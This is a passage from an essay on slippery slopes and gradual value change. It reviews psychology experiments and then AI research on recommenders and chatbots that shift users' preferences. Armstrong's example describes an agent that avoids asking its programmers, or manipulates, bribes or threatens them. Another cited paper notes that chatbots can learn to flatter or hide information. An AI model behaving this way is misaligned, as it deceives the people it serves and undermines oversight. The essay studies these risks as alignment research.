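The same uncertainty makes slippery slopes hard to count, and there seems to be no general tally of predicted slides. In 2003, Volokh called for statistical models and historical case studies of slippery slopes and suggested some changes in the law to study. The top rate of US income tax was 2 per cent in the 1890s and 91 per cent in the 1950s, though it has since fallen to less than half of that. Federal law banned employers from discriminating by race, sex and religion in 1964, by age in 1967 and by disability in 1990. Each series could be a slippery slope, or it could come from a steady shift in public opinion that would have produced the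 last law without the first.

Volokh also gives two cases in which someone denied that a slope existed and the later step came anyway. In 1993, a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, said a measure on cigarette machines would not lead to a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000, her commission banned smoking in public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. In 1994, a Kentucky newspaper dismissed as "arrant nonsense" the idea that a hate crime law would lead to acceptance of gay marriage. Five years later, Vermont's highest court ruled that same-sex couples must have the benefits of marriage, and it cited the state's own hate crime and anti-discrimination laws among its reasons. These cases show that a confident denial can be wrong. They provide little evidence of how often slides happen, because Volokh picked them to show that slopes are real, and nobody lists the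 warnings that proved wrong.

Even a complete list would be hard to interpret. Rizzo and Whitman point out that a persuasive warning can stop the slide it predicts, so the best warnings may look like false alarms. Slides that do happen can also mislead, because once B is law, people easily assume that powerful social forces had made it inevitable, as Volokh (2002) observes in a draft of his article. A fairer test would compare how often B became law in places that took the first step and in similar places that narrowly rejected it.

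Before they decide, voters can check for one of the mechanisms by surveying people on how they rank 0, A and B. If hardly anyone ranks A last, the kind of slide in the camera example is unlikely, and group one can vote for the policy it wants.

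## Experiments comparing gradual and sudden change

Volokh suspected that people sometimes resist many small changes less than one large change. Psychologists can test this by leading one group to an outcome in small steps and another to the same outcome in a single jump, then comparing how many people in each group accept it. The few experiments that do this have produced conflicting results, and a replication of the best-known one did not reproduce its finding.

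Even if gradual change does win more acceptance, the people who accept it may not have changed their values. Suppose the traffic on a quiet street grows by a few cars a month for ten years. A resident might not notice, and might be astonished to hear a recording from her first year. Her standard for what counts as quiet may be what it always was. Or she might know that the street has become busier but still call it quiet because she now compares it with last year, in which case her standard for using the word has moved. Or she might come to enjoy the bustle and turn down a house on a street as quiet as hers used to be. Of the three, only the last is a change in her values, like the head teacher's.

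These cases look the same from outside because she doesn't complain in any of them. But if she simply hadn't noticed, the old recording could be enough to make her object, and her objection would come from her starting values.

### Approving someone else's false estimates

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed participants photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside, and asked them to act as watchdogs by approving or rejecting each estimate. To approve one, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the truth.

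The jar always held about $10. For the first ten rounds, one group saw accurate estimates, while the other saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round. From the eleventh round on, both groups judged the same inflated estimates of about $14.

In the first study, approvers earned 4 per cent of any estimate they approved. They also faced a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was off by more than 10 per cent. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents and cost an average of 50 cents in penalties, so approvers had little to gain from knowingly approving an inaccurate one. The table shows how often each group approved the estimates once they had reached $14.

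| Study | Participants | Approvers' pay | Gradual rise | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of the estimate, with a risk of a penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | As in Study 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | As in Study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

Gino and Bazerman argued that people in the gradual group had partly failed to notice what was happening. In Study 2, participants stopped approving after twelve rounds and estimated the money themselves, earning more for accurate estimates. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23. In Study 3, the gradual group decided faster (5.6 seconds versus 7.4) and was less likely to complete word fragments with words such as "cheat" and "fraud".

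This evidence is better explained by people failing to notice the change than by their standards shifting. Someone who misjudges the jar can approve a false estimate without becoming more tolerant of cheating. However, when participants in Study 4 earned money for being right, even the gradual group rejected four-fifths of the inflated estimates. Many of the people who approved inflated estimates in Study 1 may therefore have suspected that they were too high.

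The design also gave the gradual group more practice with false estimates. By the eleventh round, the gradual group had already seen seven estimates that were more than 10 per cent too high, while the sudden group had seen none. In Study 1, approvals in the sudden group rose from 3 per cent in the eleventh round to 37 per cent in the sixteenth, so people may also have been getting used to the jump. A fairer test would show both groups the same number of inflated estimates.

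A more serious reason not to rely on these results is that Bazerman no longer stands by the paper's claims. He wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original results. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors' web page *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, which covers where the paper's data came from. According to the page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data.

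Harvard fired Gino in May 2025, according to a review of Bazerman's book *Inside An Academic Scandal*. The review describes evidence of fraudulent data in a different paper she co-authored, published in 2012. Gino has denied falsifying data, and evidence about one paper doesn't show what happened in another. But because the replication failed, the difference between 52 and 24 per cent is not an established fact about gradual change.

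### Whether people's own dishonesty grows

Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The Slippery Slope*, studied people who could lie for money themselves, rather than people watching someone else cheat. In one task, participants solved problems, reported their own scores and threw away their worksheets. The worksheets looked anonymous, but a hidden code let the researchers match each one to the score its owner had claimed.

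In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, one group's pay for each solved problem rose over three rounds from 25 cents to $1 and then to $2.50. Another group earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 per problem in the last. People whose opportunities to cheat grew gradually cheated at twice the rate of those in the other conditions.

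Welsh and colleagues explain this by moral disengagement, in which people find excuses for acting against their own standards. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope* gives the example of someone who thinks "No one got hurt" after a small lapse and then feels able to do something slightly worse. The researchers weakened the effect by putting people in a more vigilant frame of mind, known as a prevention focus. If excuses are the mechanism, the people making them haven't come to value dishonesty, because they still think cheating needs an excuse.

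Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, also used jars of pennies, but let people choose how much to lie. Each participant advised a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, on how much money a jar held. The participant had a better view of the jar, and in some rounds would earn more if the partner guessed too high. The researchers estimated the size of each lie by comparing this advice with the same person's advice when accuracy paid best.

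In the first experiment, 55 participants each gave a partner advice 60 times under each set of incentives. They overstated the amount by £7 on average when lying helped them and hurt the partner, by about £13 when it helped both, and by close to zero when it helped the partner at their own expense. The lies grew over the 60 rounds only when participants stood to gain from them. In a second experiment with 25 people, lies that benefited only the participant also grew, while lies that benefited only the partner did not reliably grow. Tiredness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the growth, since it would presumably have affected both kinds of lie.

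Engelmann and Fehr (2016) note in *The slippery slope of dishonesty*, a commentary on the study, that the increase was small. The average participant's trend was roughly half a standard deviation above zero, so many people's lies may have stayed the same or shrunk. Garrett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between the round number and the size of the lie, but they calculated it after averaging everyone's lies in each round, which hides the variation between people.

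Twenty-five participants also gave their advice inside a brain scanner. The researchers focused on a region made up mostly of the amygdala, which is involved in processing emotion. A lie of a given size produced a weaker response there if it came later in the session. The more the response fell from one lie to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow. Garrett and colleagues suggest that discomfort normally limits dishonesty but fades with repetition.

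The amygdala responds to many things besides guilt, so the scans don't measure discomfort directly. Engelmann and Fehr recommend tracking physical signs of arousal and asking people whether they are aware that their standards are falling. The neuroscientist Tom Johnstone, quoted in Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, says the brain finding needs replication in a larger sample. The experiment also has no sudden-change condition, so it can show that lies grow when people set their own pace, but not that gradual change takes them further than sudden change would.

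Another possible reason for rising dishonesty is the cheat-at-the-end effect, in which people cheat more when they think an opportunity is about to disappear. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) discusses it alongside the slippery slope because both concern repeated chances to be dishonest. The effect would explain a jump in the last few rounds better than a steady rise over sixty.

### Severe corruption in one leap

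Köbis and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, found the opposite of a slippery slope. In their game, players competed for a public contract and could offer the official who awarded it a minor bribe, such as an invitation to a banquet, or a severe one, such as a private holiday. Across four experiments, people were more likely to choose severe corruption when it was available immediately than when they had already engaged in minor corruption. The researchers kept the payoffs constant, so the difference was not due to money.

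This result doesn't directly contradict Welsh and colleagues. Their participants told the same kind of lie in every round, for more money each time, whereas players in the bribery game had to move to a worse kind of act. Someone who pays two bribes has to justify corruption twice, while someone who takes a single lucrative opportunity can treat it as an exception. A small lapse can also make people more careful. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors* calls the evidence for slippery slopes mixed and describes people who do good deeds to make up for an act of misconduct.

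Small steps also give people more chances to stop. Suppose 70 per cent of officials would accept a small bribe, and half of those would go on to accept a large one. Then 35 per cent would end up taking the large bribe. If 40 per cent would accept the large bribe as a first offer, the sudden route would lead more officials to take it, even though those who had already accepted a small bribe would be more likely to do so (50 per cent compared with 40 per cent).

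### Judging by a standard that has moved

None of the experiments on dishonesty shows clearly whether people changed their idea of what counts as dishonest. A simpler way to detect a change in someone's standard is to show them the same thing twice and see whether they classify it differently. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) did this in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. Participants saw a thousand dots, one at a time, in shades from very blue to very purple, and said whether each was blue.

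The proportion of dots from the blue half of the range stayed at a half for one group and eventually fell to 6 per cent for the other. As blue dots became rare, people in the second group started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become less common, or offered them money for consistent judgements. A sudden drop in blue dots had much the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common instead, people applied the word "blue" more narrowly.

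The same thing happened with moral judgements. Participants acted as an ethics committee and read research proposals that ranged from clearly ethical to clearly unethical. As the unethical proposals became rarer, participants began to reject some proposals they would have approved before.

So a standard can shift even when the change is sudden, and even when people know that something is changing. The shift can also make people stricter. A hospital that had eliminated its most serious errors might start to treat smaller ones as serious, and its patients would probably welcome that. But if a committee meant to keep the same rule throughout, such a shift would mean it had failed, and its decision on each proposal would depend partly on what else it had read that day. It could guard against this by comparing each new proposal with a few of its early decisions, which is a simple version of checking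 against a stored original.

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) looked for shifts in people's standards outside the laboratory in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*. They used more than two billion Twitter posts to measure how often people in different US counties talked about the weather, and compared this with local temperatures. People commented more on an unusual temperature if it had been rare there in recent years, and less after repeated exposure. The researchers estimated that people's idea of normal weather depends mainly on what they experienced between two and eight years earlier.

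A baseline that moves like this can hide a large change as long as the change is steady. Suppose a town warms by 0.03°C a year and its residents compare each year's weather with the weather five years earlier. After sixty years, the town is 1.8°C warmer, but the residents still see a difference of only 0.15°C.

Moore and colleagues also measured whether the posts expressed positive or negative feelings. Unusual temperatures continued to make people's posts more negative even after people stopped remarking on them. This is some evidence that people still minded the new weather. However, the words in a short post are only a rough guide to how someone feels, and Twitter users aren't typical of the population.

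### Standards that move between generations

A standard can also move without anyone changing their mind. *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (Daniel Pauly, 1995) describes how this happens among fisheries scientists. Each generation tends to treat the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal and to measure later losses against them. By the time the next generation takes over, the stocks have shrunk, and the new scientists treat the smaller stocks as normal. A shifting baseline is this habit of judging change against the recent past instead of the original state.

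If a stock falls by a fifth during each scientist's career, each generation sees only that loss. After five successive careers, about a third of the original stock is left (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A scientist who compared it with the original figure would know that two-thirds had gone.

Pauly thought old anecdotes could help restore the missing comparison. He mentioned a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, fished for mackerel in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his nets. A biologist can't get a reliable count from an anecdote like this, but can learn from it that an animal now missing from the area was once common enough to be a nuisance.

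Pauly's essay argued for the idea without testing it. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) tested it in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*, which surveyed 108 fishers from three generations. Compared with the youngest fishers, the oldest named five times as many species and four times as many fishing sites as once plentiful or productive but now depleted. Few of the young fishers knew that large fish had ever been common. Older people may exaggerate the catches of their youth, but exaggeration is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

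The young fishers might well have been horrified to learn what their grandparents had seen. They had never held an earlier standard themselves, so a survey that followed each person through life could show no shift at all.

### Making a gradual change look sudden

People may fail to notice a change because of how the evidence is presented. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of presenting a warming climate. Some participants saw a graph of each winter's temperature, which rose slowly and unevenly. Others saw a record of whether a lake had frozen each winter. The two displays reflected equivalent trends.

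In experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change 0.4 of a standard deviation higher than those who did not. This means that about 61 per cent of the time, a random person who saw the lake record would give a higher rating than a random person who did not. Follow-up experiments with another 398 people suggested that the lake record had this effect because a lake that used to freeze nearly every winter and now seldom does seems to have changed at a particular moment, even though the underlying trend is gradual.

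Liu and colleagues call this an illusion of a sudden shift. It is an odd remedy, because people who saw the lake record were more alert to a real change but partly mistaken about its shape. The experiment varied only the display, and participants had just seen decades of data on one page, whereas someone who lives beside the lake sees one winter a year and has to remember the others. Still, the lake record works like a Schelling fence, because it turns a gradual change into a line that is visibly crossed or not.

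### Whether anyone came to value the new state

The studies of gradual change mostly measure whether people notice, speak up or behave differently. They give little information about whether people would choose the old state or the new one.

| Study | Compares a gradual path with a sudden one? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Gino and Bazerman | Yes | An unnoticed change, but the replication failed |
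| Welsh and colleagues | Yes | More cheating on the gradual path, through excuses |
| Köbis and colleagues | Yes | Less severe corruption on the gradual path |
| Garrett and colleagues | No | Growing lies, with awareness not measured |
| Levari and colleagues | Yes, for the coloured dots | A moved standard on either path |
| Moore and colleagues | No | A moved standard for what is worth remarking on, without more liking |
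| Pauly | No | An account of how standards move between generations |
| Liu and colleagues | Only in how the data look | A gradual change that is harder to notice |

None of these studies shows people coming to value the new state. Garrett and colleagues' experiment comes closest, because a person who no longer minds lying might be starting to approve of it. But someone can stop feeling guilty about a lie and still believe it was wrong.

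This is mostly a gap in what the researchers measured, and it doesn't show that values stay the same. Bardi's research suggests that emigrants' values move towards those of their new country, but it included no comparable group that experienced the same change all at once.

To detect a change of values, researchers would need to ask participants to compare the original state directly with the current one. After the gradual changes, they could show participants both states, correct any false beliefs about either, and let them return freely to the original. Participants who had preferred the original but missed the change would mostly want to go back. So would those whose standard had shifted, once they saw the two states side by side. Participants who understood the difference and chose to stay, though they had refused the same move at the start, would show that their preferences had changed.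 Gino and Bazerman could not have offered this choice in their task, because participants were judging a fact about a jar.

### What a short session can say about decades

Most of these experiments lasted a single session. Garrett and colleagues' participants could lie sixty times under one arrangement, and Gino and Bazerman's approvers judged sixteen estimates in a row. A single session can show that a small shift can happen, but not whether it would continue, level off or reverse over years. We can't assume that lies would keep growing at the same rate, since larger lies are easier to catch and the people they harm may start asking questions.

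Laboratory experiments could understate what happens over decades. Participants can usually remember how the session began, whereas someone thinking back thirty years may have forgotten how things began, or may never have known. Participants also don't change jobs, make new friends or build a life that depends on the new state within an hour. Those things changed the head teacher, and experiments with jars of pennies can't reproduce them.

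These experiments could also overstate the danger. In real life, people can sleep on a decision, read old records, hear from critics and see the consequences of what they have accepted. The experimenter removes most of these chances to correct course and controls the size and timing of the steps. The stakes are also small in most of the experiments, and a person who bends the truth for a few dollars from a research budget might not do so with a client or a friend.

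Studies of real life can cover more time than experiments, but researchers can't control the conditions. The Gulf of California had no comparison group of fishers who lost the same fish suddenly, so nobody can say whether a sudden loss would have provoked more resistance. A better study might compare towns that reached the same tax rate or number of street cameras, some in one vote and others over ten years. Residents could write down at the start what they would refuse to accept, then reread their answers at the end.

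## AI systems that change what their users want

A psychologist who tests gradual change decides the size of each step beforehand, but on a video site a recommender system chooses the steps as it goes. It shows a viewer what it predicts he will click on, then adjusts to what he does next. Its developers mean it to give people what they want, but what people watch can change what they want. A system rewarded for satisfying viewers can therefore either find videos that suit their tastes or shift their tastes towards videos that are easier to supply. Training can favour shifting tastes even if no developer intended it.

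### An agent that would rather not ask

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studied a related problem in AI agents that learn their values from people. While such an agent is learning new values, the ones it already has can give it a reason to influence what it learns.

His example is an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and gives each a probability of one half. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake or death is worth one unit if it is the right thing to produce, and nothing otherwise. Before acting, the agent can ask its programmers which is right.

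A badly designed agent judges every outcome by the divided values it has now. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units. If it asks, it considers both answers equally likely and will act on the one it gets. The cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths 1.5, for an average of 1, so it doesn't ask.

Armstrong's first correction is to judge each result by the values the agent would hold when it acted. The cake is then worth 1 and the deaths 3, so asking is worth 2 on average and the agent asks. But if it can already predict that the programmers will say "cake", asking is worth only 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it prefers not to hear the answer. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have been eager to ask.

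An agent in this position could also influence the people who answer its questions. Armstrong suggests that it could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or ask leading questions. In extreme cases it could bribe or threaten them, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers it wanted.

To prevent this, Armstrong requires that none of the agent's actions change the probability it expects to give to any set of values. An agent that can predict the answer "cake" must then already be certain that cakes are right, so it gains nothing by staying silent. The requirement must also hold given any additional fact, because otherwise the agent could still benefit from avoiding a statement such as "the right option is the harder one". Armstrong didn't know how to build such an agent.

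He also describes a more practical design, which compensates the agent when its values change. Suppose the agent expects to score 10 if it keeps its old values, and 30 by the new values if it adopts them. At the moment of change, the design subtracts 30 and adds 10, so the agent expects 10 either way and has no reason to cause or prevent the change. In general, when the agent's utility function changes from u to v, it then maximises v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change), where E is the expected value. One drawback is that the agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

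The people in Armstrong's example may not change their opinions. Someone who gives a careless answer because she is tired can still hold the same opinion the next morning. A recommender's score, however, depends on what its users enjoy, so it can raise the score by changing what they enjoy.

### A person with two reward functions

The standard model of an AI that makes a series of decisions is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores each step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds to this model a person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers the preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how the person judges the AI. The AI's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function.

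In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but a recommender can turn him into a conspiracy theorist by showing him some. If it stops, he goes back to disliking them. The same action gets a different score depending on whether Bob judges it as someone who dislikes conspiracy theories or as a conspiracy theorist.

| Who judges | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
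| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

The scores from each version of Bob apply whichever state Bob is in. Natural Bob doesn't want conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to like them. Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the recommender acts ten times.

| Standard | Always show them | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob at each moment | 800 | 100 |
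| Bob at the end | 1,000 | 100 |

On the second standard, Bob scores the first action at −100 and the other nine at 100 each. With only two actions, the recommender would leave him alone, because 20 is more than 0. With three, it would convert him, because 100 is more than 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change. If the best average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that adds up the scores of each moment will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead for the later gains to outweigh any fixed loss at the start.

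If natural Bob scored the idea far below −100 because he really hated it, the other Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop. Comparing their scores this way also assumes that both Bobs use the same scale, as Pettigrew's averaging does.

Including θ in the state lets the model describe how Bob changes, but somebody still has to choose which version of Bob's reward function counts.

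Carroll and colleagues show how hard this choice is with a second example that has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. A digital personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes when tired and welcomes once she has energy. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. But a rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one wrong.

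### Eight standards and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give an AI, and two more of their examples help show how the objectives differ. In one, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to start, but he would hate being a poet once he became one. In the other, readers respond well to clickbait at first, then become disillusioned with everything the system recommends.

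| Objective | Who judges each action | An example of what goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The person at the start | Derek has to remain an unhappy poet |
| Real-time | The person at that moment | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist |
| Final | The person at the end | Bob becomes one even if the AI acts only once |
| Natural shifts | The person as he would have become without the AI | Derek becomes a poet here too |
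| Constrained real-time | The person at that moment, but the AI must not alter how he would have changed | The trainer can't help Diana |
| Myopic | The person now, with later effects ignored | The reader gets clickbait |
| Privileged | One version of the person that somebody has picked out | Somebody has to pick, and may pick badly |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every version he could become, all of whom must find the AI at least as good as its doing nothing | The trainer can't help Diana |

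The initial standard, which judges the system by what the user wanted at the start, protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system, it will keep him one, and it will convert him again if he drifts back towards his natural state by chance. The privileged standard includes coherent extrapolated volition, so it shares the problem of deciding which idealized version of a person to trust.

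Carroll and colleagues think that common training methods resemble some of these objectives. Training a recommender on clicks over time comes close to the real-time objective. Developers often train chatbots by having people compare finished answers, which is closer to the final standard because people judge an answer after it has affected them. A chatbot can then score well by flattering them or hiding information. The matches are rough, but they suggest that an AI could learn to influence people without anyone making influence its goal.

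Shortening an AI's planning horizon is a safeguard with a drawback. An AI that considers only its next action can't learn a twenty-step plan for changing someone, but it also can't account for the harm that clickbait does later. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Giving a recommender a short horizon also does little to prevent a stepwise acceptable chain. Suppose there are ten stages between natural Bob and the conspiracy theorist. At every stage, Bob scores the next stage's videos at 12 and his present ones at 10, though at the start he would have scored the last stage's videos at −100. A recommender that always offers whichever of the two he would enjoy more now will eventually turn him into the conspiracy theorist. It does this without planning ahead, and Bob gets what he prefers each time, so von Weizsäcker would call this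 an improvement sequence. The recommender stops only if its objective refers to Bob's original preferences, or to those he would have had without it.

Comparing a person with how he would have developed without the AI also rules out help that people want. Carroll and colleagues count any departure from that course as influence, even an accidental one, but a language tutor or a therapy chatbot is supposed to change how people develop. The "unambiguously desirable" standard allows such changes only if no version of the person objects. Under that standard, the AI may only do nothing in Bob's and Diana's cases.

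### How a change came about

Ammann suggests looking at how preferences change instead of at the preferences themselves. In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because of how it came to power, whatever people think of its policies.

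She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it at first but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches whatever a recommender offers, sees many jazz videos, and becomes obsessed. All three end up with the same harmless taste, so the difference between the cases must lie in how they acquired it.

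Ammann proposes judging a change in values by how far the person determined the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel's case meets these criteria, Elsa's doesn't, and Finley's is somewhere in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but they didn't go looking for jazz, and the recommender may have encouraged compulsive viewing. Ammann offers the criteria as a starting point and expects difficult cases in education and parenting.

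The second half of Ammann's claim concerns AI that keeps people as they are. An assistant that suggests hobbies based on a man's existing interests may never show him one he would have to learn to like. The initial standard has this fault, and so does any assistant that treats the first preferences it learns as final. Ammann thinks a society that prevented people from developing new values would deprive them of an important freedom.

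One of Ammann's readers objected that a good change might require a person to give up the ability to stop, as when crossing a bridge where stopping in the middle is dangerous. Ammann saw the appeal of this but would rather miss some good changes than give up the criterion. She would not press a button that made everyone peaceful unless people could somehow opt out.

### When the user agrees every time

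The criterion works less well for a chain of changes that someone has agreed to at every step. Suppose Nadia uses a news assistant that must get her permission before it changes what it shows her. At first she reads a mixture of views. The assistant asks if she would like slightly more commentary from the writers she reads most, and she says yes. It makes a similar proposal every month, and she can refuse, pause it or restore the original settings at any time. Three years later, she reads only partisan commentary and despises anyone who votes for the other side, including her brother. She would have refused this in the first month, but she now thinks she was naive then.

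Nadia chose each change and could have stopped at any time, so she seems to pass both of Ammann's tests. So does Gandhi if he takes each pill freely.

A defender of the criterion who argued that Nadia can't really change course, because she no longer wants to, would have to say the same of Daniel, who no longer wants to live without jazz. If losing the wish to go back made a change illegitimate, hardly any lasting change of values would be legitimate.

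It seems more promising to ask who determined the whole series of changes. Daniel decided to explore jazz and had some idea of what he was aiming for, whereas Nadia only accepted or refused what the assistant proposed. If the assistant chose the proposals that would keep her reading longest, then its objective set the direction, and it would have led her towards gardening if that had kept her reading longer. Nadia is like the teacher whose head plans her move into management one day at a time.

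This can't be the full answer, since a good piano teacher also plans steps towards something the pupil can't yet appreciate. But the teacher will say where the lessons lead if the pupil asks. The assistant could similarly tell Nadia where readers who accept its proposals usually end up, and show her the first month's news beside the current version.

If Nadia were told this in the first month, she would judge the outcome by her starting values and probably refuse, but by the thirtieth month she might look at both versions and prefer the partisan one. Telling her early protects her more, but it also gives her something close to a veto based on her starting values, which could block a change she would have been right to make. Consent to each step is still worth having because it would have protected Elsa from drugs and coercion, but it doesn't show that Nadia consented to the result.

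### From simulated users to real ones

Carroll and other colleagues studied recommenders in a 2022 paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. According to Carroll and colleagues' later description, they used simulated users and had a system learn from past behaviour what the users preferred and how those preferences changed. They assumed that people usually but not always choose what they like best, and that this relation between preferences and choices stays fixed. They judged the recommender against the preferences users would have developed without it. A simulation like this can test whether a method would detect or discourage influence, but it can't show how easily real people's preferences change, because the researchers decide how easily the simulated users' preferences do.

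Studies of real users disagree about whether recommender systems create echo chambers, where people mostly see views they already hold. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites randomised trials and observational studies that found this effect, as well as studies with opposing findings. It says that systematic reviews haven't reached a definite conclusion.

For chatbots, Qiu and colleagues cite experiments in which AI influenced people's opinions through conversation, writing suggestions and search results. An experiment that questions people right after they talk to a chatbot measures persuasion, but it can't show whether they still hold the new opinion a month later, or whether their values changed along with their factual beliefs. Qiu and colleagues note that influence need not be harmful or irreversible.

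### Beliefs that go round in a loop

The lock-in hypothesis is that language models and their users can reinforce each other's opinions. A model learns opinions from its users and repeats them, the users become more confident, and the next version of the model learns from those more confident users. Lock-in occurs when a belief becomes so entrenched that people can hardly change it, even with opposing evidence.

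In one mathematical model, an AI and a group of users estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement every round and combines it with what the AI reports. The AI bases its report on the users' earlier opinions, but the users treat the report as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice.

Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each user's opinion, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. Confidence passed from the users to the AI and back is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while evidence from actual measurements accumulates only at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. If it is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth. In 15 numerical runs with the product at 1.1, every group settled on a false value.

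With a hundred users, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1 for lock-in to happen. This threshold assumes that the weight the AI gives each user doesn't shrink as the number of users grows. If the AI divided a total weight of 1 equally among them, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would happen only if users trusted the AI's opinion more than their own. The model also concerns a quantity with a correct value, so it describes false beliefs better than changed preferences.

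Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in natural language, using a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people with opinions on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The same model played an authority that summarised everyone's opinions and reported the summary to them. On all four topics tested, the simulated people's opinions converged near one extreme of the scale. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and no new evidence arrived during the discussion, whereas real people argue with each other, check facts and stop listening.

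### A year of real conversations

For field data, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They couldn't observe anyone's beliefs directly, so they measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were.

They arranged the ideas in a tree, with closely related ones on neighbouring branches. Their main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest branch that contains both ideas in a random pair. The score runs from 0, when the ideas are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. In a tree of a million ideas, the score would be 0.5 if the smallest branch shared by each pair held a thousand. For most of the tests, they used only ideas about morality, politics or religion.

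On this measure, diversity fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers also looked at three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. If the loop were operating, diversity should start to fall faster, or rise more slowly, after each switch, because the new version would have learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three. Other measures mostly agreed for two of the switches but gave weak or conflicting results for the third.

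A trend across all users can change because different people have started using the site. Qiu and colleagues therefore followed the most active 1 per cent of users over time and compared each person's messages before and after the switches. Across six combinations of measures and messages, every estimate indicated less diversity, but only two were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed significance, with p = 0.07, meaning a result at least this strong would occur about 7 per cent of the time if the switches had no effect. Another measure had p = 0.98, which is no evidence of an effect. The six tests use overlapping data, so their agreement on direction is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

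The switches may have had an effect despite the null results, since people's messages vary a lot and a small effect would be hard to detect. But the null results make it unreasonable to treat the hypothesis as established. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why diversity fell after the switches. A new version might have been better at certain tasks, so people used it more for those.

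Even a clear fall in the diversity of users' questions would be only indirect evidence about their values. Someone could change his mind about abortion while asking about the same range of subjects. Another person could ask about fewer subjects because she now uses the chatbot mainly for work, without changing her mind about anything.

Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments. AI companies could run these on their own chatbots, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some people. To separate lasting change from short-lived persuasion, researchers would need to question the same people before and during months of chatbot use, and again after several weeks without the chatbot.

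## Gradual AI takeoff and the slow loss of human control

In a gradual takeoff, very capable AI arrives after years of visible intermediate stages. Many people in the AI industry think going slowly is the best protection, because people can see what each stage does, object to what they dislike and correct it before the next. But the same stages could also lead people to hand over control of their economy and government in steps that each make sense, without anyone choosing the result. Researchers would have trouble studying this, because they can compare people who use a chatbot with people who don't, but they have no second society to compare with one that adopts AI over twenty years.

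### The case for a gradual takeoff

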